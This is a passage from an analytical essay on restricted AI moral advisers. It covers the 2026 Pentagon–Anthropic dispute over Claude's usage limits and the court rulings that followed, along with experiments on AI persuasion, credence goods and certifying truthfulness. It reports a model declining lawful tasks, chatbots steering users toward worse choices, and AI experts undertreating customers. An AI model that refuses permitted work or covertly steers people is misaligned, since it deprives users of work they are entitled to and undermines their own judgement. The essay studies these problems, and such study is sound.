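The harm from one leak depends partly on the voting rule. If seven of the 12 members must approve a proposal, one steered vote decides the outcome only when exactly six of the other 11 are in favour. This happens about 23 percent of the time if each is equally likely to vote either way, but only about 4 percent of the time if each is 80 percent likely to approve. If approval must be unanimous, one member whom an outside adviser has turned against the proposal can always block it.

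Members also influence one another before they vote. A member who consults an outside adviser can present its arguments as her own, so the restriction no longer keeps them from the other 11. The arguments are somewhat less persuasive coming from her, because she can't produce as many claims as a chatbot or produce them as quickly. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary people shifted opinions by about a third as much as AI did. But the other members know her and may trust her more than a machine. If she chairs the discussion or drafts the recommendation, she has much more influence than her one vote gives her.

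A leak can also be harmless or useful. If the outside chatbot finds an arithmetical error in the panel's estimate of climate damage, the other members can check the correction without trusting the chatbot. But they can't check a claim that distance in time makes a harm matter less, so they have to weigh the argument, and knowing its source helps. If the leaker tells them, they can ask what the chatbot left out or put the opposite case to it. If she conceals the source, as many employees do, they may mistake the chatbot's argument for an experienced colleague's independent judgement. Courts face a similar problem with jurors who secretly research their cases.

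Concealment is most dangerous when several members leak to the same adviser. If three of them separately reach the same conclusion, the panel will treat their agreement as evidence, though all three may be repeating one chatbot's answer. This can also happen across institutions. A hundred panels of 12 with a leakage rate of 15 percent would contain about 180 leakers. If most of them used one popular chatbot that leaned towards a high discount rate, they would push dozens of decisions in the same direction without any single panel seeing anything unusual.

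## Whether states accept limits built in by a supplier

A finance ministry that worries about leakage wants a restricted adviser, but other parts of a state may not, especially if a supplier sets the limits. The best-documented refusal is by the US Department of Defense, renamed the Department of War in 2025. In February 2026 it broke with Anthropic, which develops Claude, over two uses that Anthropic would not allow: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision.

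### Limits the department had already accepted

The department had worked under both limits for about a year. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude made for national security work. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited the two disputed uses. While that policy was in force, the department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

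In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them and kept two. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that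 the department needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with designating its supplier a risk.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments like Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Formal notices followed in early March under two procurement laws.

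### The fear that a model will decline

The department's strongest argument is that commanders can't plan around a system that may decline a lawful order. If the department gave a model 10,000 tasks a day and the model wrongly declined one in 100,000, it would decline a task about every ten days, and nobody would know in advance which one. This would be a nuisance in most office work, but in missile defence it could lead to the destruction of a city. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the appeals court that later sided with the department thought it reasonable to worry that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

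The actual incidents were much milder. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

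A third episode probably did more to harden the department's position. According to Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic said in December 2025 that it could make exceptions to its two limits if the department called for authorisation in real time. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael thought it was claiming a role in approving military operations. Thayer (2026) makes the same complaint more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a policy institute that supports the department, arguing that a vendor with control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

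Anthropic also objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because, Amodei wrote, it was not yet reliable enough given the harm a mistake could cause. If he was right, removing the limit would have given the department a weapon that attacked when it should not have. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not have covered the cases that worried him most.

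Both sides accepted that the department makes military decisions. They disagreed over whether a supplier may decide what its product is fit for. Truck makers do this when they state a maximum load, but the owner can still overload the truck and accept the risk. A model trained to decline a task takes that choice away from the owner, so it mattered a good deal whether Anthropic's limits were in the contract or in Claude itself.

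### One designation struck down, another upheld

For the version the department was using, the two disputed limits were in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, because it could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The department first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It later dropped that argument and said the danger was that Anthropic might "poison" future versions before delivery.

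Future versions matter because the department will keep needing them. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court in Washington said at a hearing that it made little difference which version the judges considered, since AI would be totally different in three months. A buyer that tests one model thoroughly may still depend on the supplier's intentions for the next.

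The department had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the second. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department gets vital technology during a war. In the final rulings, Lin again sided with Anthropic and the Washington court with the department.

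| | Lin's ruling, 27 August | Appeals court's ruling, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk, under the law in question | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No. Openly insisting on contract limits is not sabotage | Yes. Training Claude to decline tasks manipulates its design |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
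| Did it matter that Anthropic got no hearing first? | Yes. This violated its right to due process | No. The department notified it promptly and let it respond afterwards |
| Result | First designation struck down | Second designation upheld |

Judge Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But the majority held that the law applies to what a supplier does, regardless of its motive. The law covers anyone who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that these words imply a bad motive. National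 Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" more neutrally, to include openly training a model to decline certain tasks.

Henderson thought the majority's reading stretched the law much too far. She wrote that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign saboteurs, and that under this reading a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. The majority answered that the department had acted on real uncertainty about whether Claude would perform. But almost any trained-in limit creates some such uncertainty, so it is hard to see which limits the same reasoning would not cover.

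The two judgments don't formally conflict, because they interpret different laws. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it, but it may not forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that Lin's permanent injunction against the wider measures remains in force. Nobody disputed in either case that the department can choose another vendor. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would therefore have stopped the government from punishing it for its limits, but would not have obliged anyone to buy a product with those limits.

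Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

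### What the department bought instead

The department had alternatives and moved to them quickly. Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, and an earlier MeriTalk report lists OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini among the replacements on classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of September, the department expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems by October.

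OpenAI says it kept limits too. In principles published in July and quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company says its defence contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". The first two are very close to the limits Anthropic lost its contract over.

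This could be consistent with Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" if OpenAI's limits prohibit only what the law or the department's own policy already prohibits, or if the department decides when they apply. The department may also have trusted OpenAI more, or wanted a second supplier badly enough to accept wording it had rejected from the first. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just won the business.

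If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department was willing to sign limits that looked much like Anthropic's, but objected to a supplier that might use them to overrule it. A state that had rejected one company's limits could therefore accept a restricted adviser from another, provided the state controlled how the limits were interpreted. Such limits, however, give little protection against a state that wants to get around them.

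The department still wanted Claude. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin cites reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity in April. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan site's account of a CNBC interview and report, says the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In the 20 November interview, Michael said Anthropic was still definitely a supply chain risk.

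Officials tolerated a supplier's limits most readily where no rival offered the same capability. In the break-even condition, the restriction cost depends on the best unrestricted alternative. Suppose that, on quality alone, a restricted model is worth 95 to the department and an unrestricted one 92. The department will switch only if it values its freedom of action at more than 3 points. Once the rival reaches 95, the department has no reason to stay. A supplier can therefore insist on its limits while it leads, but leads in this market have been short.

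Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. It warned the court that reinstating the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, yet it went public in November valued at almost $2 trillion. A small company selling only restricted advisers to governments would find it much harder to turn down a customer of this size.

### Differences between a weapon and an adviser

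Anthropic's limits covered uses of Claude, so an officer could still ask it to argue at any length about whether a bombing campaign was justified. OpenAI's third limit is closer to a limit on moral advice, because it keeps AI from making high-stakes decisions. But the company describes its role as helping to "inform those decisions", and a persuasive adviser can influence people a lot by informing them. Restricting an adviser would limit how it informs decisions, which OpenAI's terms leave open.

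The military's fear of a refusal at the wrong moment also applies less to a restricted adviser. If an adviser answers every question with a yes or a number, a minister knows before she asks that she won't get an explanation. She may find it much less useful than Claude, but she can plan around its limits. If it frustrates her, she can turn to her economists, whereas an air defence crew has no time to consult anyone else.

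The restriction would no longer be predictable if the supplier applied it only to certain questions. Suppose a general-purpose model answers freely about taxes but answers only yes or no when it classifies a question as moral. The discount rate is both an economic and a moral question, so the minister could not tell which kind of answer she would get. She might reasonably object, as the department did, that a private company was deciding which parts of her work it would help with.

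The appeals court's reasoning could apply to such a supplier in the United States. The law it applied lets the head of any agency exclude technology on national security grounds, and the majority did not require a bad motive. A company that trained its model to give shorter answers on moral questions would be changing the product's function, just as Anthropic did. The risk would be small if the agency had ordered the restriction, because the court was concerned with functions that the department considered authorised under its contract. An agency would also have to show that the restriction threatened national security, which is easier for a restriction on targeting than for one on discount rates.

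Moral advice could be harder to restrict than weapons in one respect. The department could describe the uses it was giving up, and its lawyers could judge whether they were lawful. A minister who accepts a restricted adviser doesn't know which arguments she is giving up, and she may suspect that the supplier is withholding them because of its own moral views. Anthropic's two limits were fairly concrete, and Hegseth still accused the company of putting Silicon Valley ideology above American lives. A company that restricted how officials could discuss what their country ought to value would be more exposed to that charge.

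All this evidence comes from one government's conduct in an unusually bitter dispute, and Lin found that the government acted out of anger at public criticism. The American state was also divided, and former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the dispute could not have taken this form in Europe. The case shows that a powerful state can reject a supplier's limits even after accepting them for a year, but it is little evidence of how often states will do so.

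### Limits that governments set for themselves

Governments sometimes restrict their own use of automated systems. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which its Treasury Board issued in 2019, sorts federal systems into four levels by the likely impact of their decisions. At the upper two levels, a person must make the final decision. The system may still recommend a decision, so the directive is closer to OpenAI's third limit than to a restriction on advice.

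The Pentagon has also limited itself. Its directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not ban autonomous weapons, but officials had to review certain systems before development and again before use. The deputy secretary could waive most of that review in cases of urgent military need.

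The Pentagon's directive and Anthropic's offer of exceptions both provided a way to relax a limit in an emergency, but under Anthropic's offer an officer would have had to call the company instead of asking a superior. That probably explains much of why the department could accept the directive but not the offer. The directive also applied to every supplier, so no contractor could win business by offering to ignore it, and the word "appropriate" left the department plenty of room for interpretation. Canada's rule is firmer, but officials can easily accept it because it leaves them with more authority.

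A finance ministry could use the same approach by writing the restriction into its purchasing requirements for an AI adviser. It could, for example, require an adviser that gives a number and a checkable calculation but no recommendation, and let companies compete to supply it. The minister could then defend the limit as her ministry's policy. Nobody could accuse the supplier of trying to run the country, and an official who wanted an exception would ask the ministry rather than the supplier.

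The disadvantage is that the ministry could also drop the restriction whenever it became inconvenient. Hegseth's January memorandum shows how quickly that can happen. It introduced the "any lawful use" clause in a section on what the department itself had called "Responsible AI", under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

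## Making a restricted adviser attractive enough to keep

A ministry is less likely to drop a restricted adviser that its officials want to use. A supplier could try to win officials over by making the adviser more useful, or by convincing them that it is safer than unrestricted rivals. Both are difficult because officials can't easily tell good moral advice from bad.

### Why honest advice is hard to sell

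Medicine, car repair and moral advice are credence goods, meaning that the customer often can't judge afterwards whether she got what she needed. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei 2025) compares human and AI experts in a small market for such a good. Each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the expert can tell which. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer.

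In theory, competition between selfish experts leads them all to give the cheap treatment and charge 3. That treatment works half the time, so the customer gains 2 on average and the expert earns 1. An honest expert who always gave the right treatment would spend 4 on average. He could charge 5 and still earn 1, and the customer would gain 5.

But a dishonest expert can also charge 5, give the cheap treatment and earn 3, which leaves the customer with an average gain of zero. If she can't tell honest experts from dishonest ones, paying 5 is worthwhile only if she thinks the expert is at least 40 percent likely to be honest. Below that, she does better with the expert who charges 3, and honest experts get no customers.

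Moral advisers can cheat in the same ways as Erlei's experts. An adviser can undertreat the minister by guessing at a discount rate, overtreat her by writing ten pages when she needs only a number, or overcharge her for research it never did. Undertreatment is a particular problem for a restricted adviser because the minister sees so little of its work that she can't tell whether an answer like "0.1 percent a year" took a week or a second.

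Erlei's markets became more efficient when experts were liable for solving the customer's problem. Such liability would be hard to apply to moral advice because nobody can establish whether the minister's problem has been solved. Letting customers verify which treatment they received did not improve efficiency. In this condition, AI experts that had data from earlier human markets set sensible prices and attracted more customers, but then undertreated them on a large scale. A checkable proof has a similar limitation, since the minister can verify every step without knowing whether it was the proof her question needed.

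### Whether users recognise a good adviser

A seller of better advice could try to build a reputation. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 490 British participants gave their views on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. They then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with other problems. It gave useful answers for about half of them and nonsense for the rest. It advised one participant with idle teammates to try daily interpretive dance and keep three varieties of potted plants.

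Participants rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the nonsensical version's at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. Both groups then received the same competent paragraphs about one of the original dilemmas, arguing for either the selfish or the generous option. Their answers moved by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot's record had no detectable effect on how far they followed the advice. After that one competent answer, the nonsensical version's average rating rose to about 1. In an earlier experiment by the same team, participants trusted a philosopher more than ChatGPT but followed identical advice from both equally.

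A third experiment, with 663 participants, varied the reasons the adviser gave. A useful version of AdviceAI recommended the selfish option with good reasons, with only a summary of the dilemma, or with absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated. Good reasons persuaded people no more than the summary did. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points towards the generous option, as far as the recommendation with only a summary moved them towards the selfish one. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal, so it needs replicating. They suggest that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it unless something looks obviously wrong.

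This weakens the case for low-bandwidth advisers. Removing the reasons did not reduce the adviser's influence, but participants rated it most trustworthy, and were most willing to follow it, when it gave good reasons. A company that cut its adviser's answers to bare recommendations might therefore lose customers without protecting the ones who stayed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a capped AI was less persuasive, but they studied whole conversations about policy, while these participants read one paragraph about a small dilemma.

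People might be more discerning when there is a right answer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave participants a choice between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One charged 2 units on each purchase and took 9 percent at the end, and the other charged 6 units and took 3 percent. For someone investing 50 units at a time, the first leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 and the second (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 before any market gains or losses, so the first is better whatever the market does. For investments of 67 units or more, the second is always better.

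Of the investors who got no advice, 64 percent chose the better fund. Before choosing, those who got advice talked with a chatbot or a person assigned to promote one of the two funds, picked at random.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot provided by a bank with a disclosed interest | 90% | 35% |
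| Layperson earning a commission | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser earning a commission | 82% | 38% |

Good judgement gave limited protection against bad advice. Among participants who had invested 67 or more, 88 percent chose the better fund without advice, but only 48 percent did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Users were slightly less satisfied with bad advice, rating the first chatbot 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one. A difference this small gives customers little help in telling good advisers from bad ones, and it would probably help even less if the advice were about a discount rate.

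Investors could have settled the choice between funds with two multiplications. The chatbots discussed the funds' fees in about 91 percent of conversations, yet led many investors to the wrong fund. An adviser that could only show these two calculations would probably have protected most people who read them. The restriction would have improved the advice, and the adviser's makers could have shown customers that it did. Makers of a moral adviser can show this only for the parts of a question that a calculation settles.

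### Disclosing what an adviser is for

The investors with the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Knowing this did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. But they did not know which fund earned the bonus, so they could not tell which way to correct for the bias, and they had no other adviser.

Disclosure worked much better in one of Erlei's experiments. Human experts could let an AI set their prices and choose treatments, and could pick the AI's objective. They most often chose self-interest or efficiency, which counts the total gain to both sides. When customers could see these objectives, experts whose AI took account of other people's gains won business from both selfish AIs and human experts. The market became very efficient even without liability. The improvement disappeared when the objectives were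 hidden.

These results suggest that people use information about an adviser more effectively when choosing one than when already listening to it. Consistent with this, participants in Landes and colleagues' second experiment said they were less willing to follow the chatbot that had talked nonsense, but its advice influenced them just as much. If this interpretation is right, a supplier of restricted advisers should concentrate on the moment when a ministry decides which adviser to install.

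The weak point is that Erlei's customers could rely on the disclosed objective because it governed the AI, whereas any company can write "serves your considered moral judgement" on its website, whether or not it is true. Erlei notes that such claims may need regulation to be credible.

A restriction has an advantage here because anyone can see that an adviser gives only numbers. The restriction could also be a credible sign of good faith if it costs dishonest sellers more than honest ones. Suppose it costs all sellers 10 in lost appeal, and costs those that profit from steering their users another 20. If customers will pay between 10 and 30 extra for a restricted adviser, only sellers that don't profit from steering will offer one. But this works only if the restriction prevents profitable steering. A seller that can still flatter its customers with a yes or no loses much less than 30, and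 can imitate honest sellers.

### Certifying truthfulness

An independent body could test advisers for buyers. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard under which AI systems must avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Certification bodies would assess whether a system is reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would rule on statements that someone has challenged. The standard could rise as AI improves.

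The proposal judges an AI's statements by whether they are true, not whether the AI believes them. If developers rewarded an AI for a falsehood but required it to be sincere, it would have an incentive to come to believe the falsehood. Judging truth also doesn't require proof that a statement harmed anyone, which is useful for moral advice because the harm may be a century away.

In the break-even condition, a trustworthy certificate gives the user a measure of the risk that doesn't depend on how reassuring the adviser sounds. But this could hurt restricted advisers, because the minister has less reason to accept short answers if an unrestricted chatbot earns the certificate. The certificate would be a good reason to switch if it covered every way the chatbot could steer her, but an adviser can steer her with true statements alone. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversations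 with more accurate claims also tended to be more persuasive.

Moral claims are also hard to certify. A certifier can check a figure for flood damage, but it would have to take a side in moral philosophy to call "distance in time makes a harm matter less" a negligent falsehood. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the institutions that judge truth and use them for censorship or propaganda, or that the institutions' mistakes could become entrenched in society's beliefs. They propose that the institutions aim only to prevent egregious untruths, leave AI systems free to propose unconventional views, and avoid binding adjudicators tightly to past rulings. These safeguards would protect open moral debate but leave most moral advice uncertified.

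A narrower certificate might suit restricted advisers better. It could cover how the developer trained the system, whether the developer rewards it for pleasing users, and whether the system did the research it charges for. An inspector could check all of this without deciding which discount rate is right.

### A duty to the user

Doctors and trustees are fiduciaries, meaning they must put another person's interests ahead of their own. The forum post *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI advisers need a similar commitment to the user's long-term interests, tempered by concern for society. A doctor serves the patient's health even when the patient would prefer to hear something else, and has duties to public health that can override both the patient's health and preferences. On this view, an adviser is sycophantic when it attends only to what the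 user wants to hear now.

A fiduciary adviser could appeal to users more than a restricted one because it could still explain itself. Users might also accept an annoying restriction if the adviser could justify it, much as patients accept a doctor who won't prescribe whatever they ask for. But users generally prefer advisers that agree with them, and developers' incentives also work against a fiduciary adviser. According to the post, developers would probably be tempted to train away any concerns their AI has about AI development, one of the subjects on which a society most needs independent advice.

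Financial regulators already impose comparable duties on many human advisers, and Greubel and colleagues suggest a test for AI. Under their "dominance screen", an AI adviser could not recommend a product when an equivalent one always pays at least as much, unless the firm documented a reason specific to the client. An auditor could enforce this by repeating the calculations.

Moral choices rarely allow such a test. A discount rate of 0.1 percent is better for people in the distant future than a rate of 1 percent, which lets people alive today keep more for themselves. An auditor might notice if an adviser recommended a low rate for flood defences and a high one for nuclear waste without explaining why, but would miss a consistent bias.

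Loyalty to the user can also be the wrong goal. If the finance minister bears almost none of the harm from a bad discount rate, an adviser devoted to her interests might help her win the next election. The adviser's duty to society is supposed to prevent this, but the post calls the balance between the two an open question. Whoever settles it will have to decide how much future people count, which was the minister's original question.

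The post also predicts that different groups will follow different advisers, with some listening to cautious ones while others race ahead. It compares this to a stag hunt turning into a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each side does best by cooperating if it expects the others to cooperate, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does best by defecting whatever the others do. A group that finds a fiduciary adviser attractive could therefore abandon it once its rivals have chosen something else.

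### Limits that users set for themselves

A user may come to resent a restriction she wanted earlier the same day. In the earlier illustration, a few conversations with an unrestricted adviser made the risk seem small enough to the user that she switched. If she had locked her settings for a month while she was still cautious, her original choice would have stayed in force.

A lock would cost a company little to add, and people wouldn't have to agree on which moral advice is good. It would also accommodate users who want different things. Someone might choose yes-or-no answers about her marriage and full conversations about her taxes. To handle emergencies, the lock could open a day after she asks, so that she has time to reconsider but isn't trapped.

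The people who most need a lock may be the least likely to use it. Someone who never saw much risk has no reason to bind herself, and someone whom an adviser has already steered may feel she has finally found a source she can trust. A lock on one chatbot also leaves all the others available. Locks can work better in institutions. A panel could vote, before seeing a difficult question, to keep its adviser restricted until the panel has reported. Members who changed their minds would then have to answer to their colleagues.

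### Searching freely and answering briefly

Limiting what an adviser can say doesn't limit how much research it can do, so a supplier could also make the restricted adviser better at finding answers without letting it say more. The adviser could work for a week and give the user only a number and a calculation, which would leave it few opportunities to steer her with words.

In the break-even illustration, a user who bore a fifth of the harm switched to the unrestricted adviser because switching gave her 15 more points of help and only 6 points of harm. If better research raised the restricted adviser's value from 85 to 95, switching would give her only 5 more points of help, and she would stay as long as she perceived at least 83 percent of the risk.

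However, rivals can copy the research. If the unrestricted adviser also improves by 10 points, the gap returns to 15, and the user leaves as before. The design keeps users only if its makers stay ahead on research or if explanations add little to a good answer. Explanations may add little for a ministry that wants a damage estimate, but they add a lot for one that must defend a moral position in parliament.

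Users also can't see how much searching the adviser did, so a company could save money by doing less. An auditor could inspect the research records, but if a user reads them herself, they become another long text that could steer her. Users may also still defer to a brief answer. In Landes and colleagues' experiment, a recommendation with no reasons was enough to change people's minds, even though the chatbot didn't claim to have spent a week on the question.

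### Restricted products that people use

Some limited assistants have many users. Erica, Bank of America's virtual assistant, chooses from predefined responses instead of composing its own, so it is roughly an adviser that answers from a fixed list. According to bank figures cited by Greubel and colleagues, Erica served nearly 50 million users and handled more than three billion interactions between its launch in 2018 and August 2025. Most of ChatGPT's rise came in those years, so less limited chatbots did not drive Erica out.

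The figures are weak evidence of whether customers like the restriction. Users averaged about 60 interactions with Erica over seven years, or eight or nine a year, and the figures don't show how many people stopped using it. Erica also gives support tied to the customer's own account, which an outside chatbot can't do unless the customer shares her details. To separate the effect of the restriction from those of access, convenience and price, the bank would have to give some customers a freely conversing assistant with the same access at the same price, and see which group came back more often.

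A doctor might keep using a medical assistant limited to published evidence because her hospital pays for it or because its search is better. But she might also value the restriction itself, since she has to justify her treatment to patients and colleagues, and a study they can read is more useful for that than a chatbot's opinion. Officials who have to defend a figure are in a similar position. A restricted adviser may do best among people who must show their reasoning to others, provided its output includes evidence they can use.

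Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use is a poor test of whether the public rewards restraint, because the disputed limits did not apply to anything ordinary customers wanted from Claude. People who moved to Claude out of admiration gave up nothing and got an adviser that was, for their purposes, unrestricted. Any users the company gained could also have come for its newer models or because the dispute was constantly in the news. Even a large gain would show only that a reputation for principle can attract customers when they don't have to sacrifice anything.

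### When careful users protect everyone

Perhaps only a few users need to be discerning. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators who copy whichever of their peers are doing best. In the basic model, enforcing the rules costs regulators money and gains them nothing, so they stop. Developers then stop complying because unsafe AI is cheaper to make, and if unsafe AI is harmful, users stop adopting it.

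The outcome can change if users are "discerning", which here means that they adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. Regulators receive funding only when people adopt AI, so those that neglect their job lose it. If developers are complying, enforcement is worthwhile for regulators when

b × x > c,

where b is the funding from adoption, x is the share of users who are discerning, and c is the cost of enforcement. The other users in this version never adopt AI. With b = 4 and c = 0.5, more than 12.5 percent of users must be discerning. With c = 5, enforcement would not pay even if all of them were. In the simulations, discerning users led to safe AI and full trust when enforcement was cheap, but they were not enough when it was expensive.

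Developers comply if the expected fine exceeds the cost of safety. With a fine of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, more than a third of users must be willing to adopt for developers to comply, even if every regulator enforces the rules. Otherwise a developer has too few customers to make paying for safety worthwhile.

Enforcement is likely to be expensive for moral advice because regulators would have to detect steering on questions that have no agreed answers. Users would also need to know which regulators are good, and judging a regulator of moral advice is not much easier than judging the advice.

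Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, let users check developers directly, and included users who adopt AI without ever checking. In one of their simulations, a developer earns 4 each time somebody uses its AI, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for unsafe AI is only 0.1. Over ten rounds, a careless user is worth 3.5 a round to a safe developer and 3.9 to an unsafe one. A careful user abandons unsafe AI after the first round, so she is worth an average of only 0.39 a round to the unsafe developer. If k is the share of careful users and everyone else is careless, safety pays when

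3.5 > 3.9 × (1 − k) + 0.39 × k,

which is true when k is above about 11 percent. A careful minority can therefore protect everyone else.

Keeping that minority careful is difficult because checking costs money, and once developers behave well, users can save that money by trusting them. In the simulations, developers settled on safe AI when checking cost very little. When a check cost 0.5, compared with a benefit of 4 from using safe AI, they repeatedly went through a cycle in which users relaxed, developers cut corners and users became careful again. When a check cost 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and most users gave up on AI. Bashir and colleagues conclude that AI will be both safe and widely used if users can afford to check at least occasionally and the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of safety. A penalty that large keeps developers building safe AI even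 while users trust them.

Restricting an adviser to checkable output reduces the work of checking, which is a good argument for that kind of restriction. If about a tenth of ministries had someone work through the proofs, the rest could benefit. But the model assumes that a check always reveals whether the AI is safe. Suppose a check exposes steering only one time in ten. A careful user then stays with an unsafe adviser for an average of about 6.5 of the ten rounds, and about 29 percent of users have to be careful before safety is the better strategy. If a check succeeds one time in a hundred, safety isn't the better strategy even if everyone checks every answer.

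## Requiring restrictions by law or by rules of procedure

If users rarely catch an adviser steering them, careful users can't keep developers honest, and a government may decide to require restrictions. It could make a market rule that forbids companies to sell unrestricted moral advice, which would cover everybody, including people who have never thought about the risk. Or it could make a procedural rule for one body, such as the panel that recommends a discount rate, allowing members to consult only restricted advisers while they deliberate. This would cover a dozen people for a few weeks and leave everyone else free to use any adviser they like.

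No country appears to have a market rule for moral advice. But Illinois, the European Union and China have each limited what AI may say or do to its users, and courts began controlling what jurors may consult long before that.

### Three laws that limit what AI does to users

| | Illinois | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Interim measures on human-like AI services |
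| In force since | 1 August 2025 | 2 February 2025 | 15 July 2026 |
| What it restricts | Therapy by AI | Manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm | Chatbots that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship |
| Who must comply | Therapists, and anyone offering therapy to the public | Anyone who sells, supplies or uses such a system | Companies offering such services to the Chinese public |
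| Who looks for breaches | The state's professional regulator | A patchwork of authorities | The Cyberspace Administration |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 per violation | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) |

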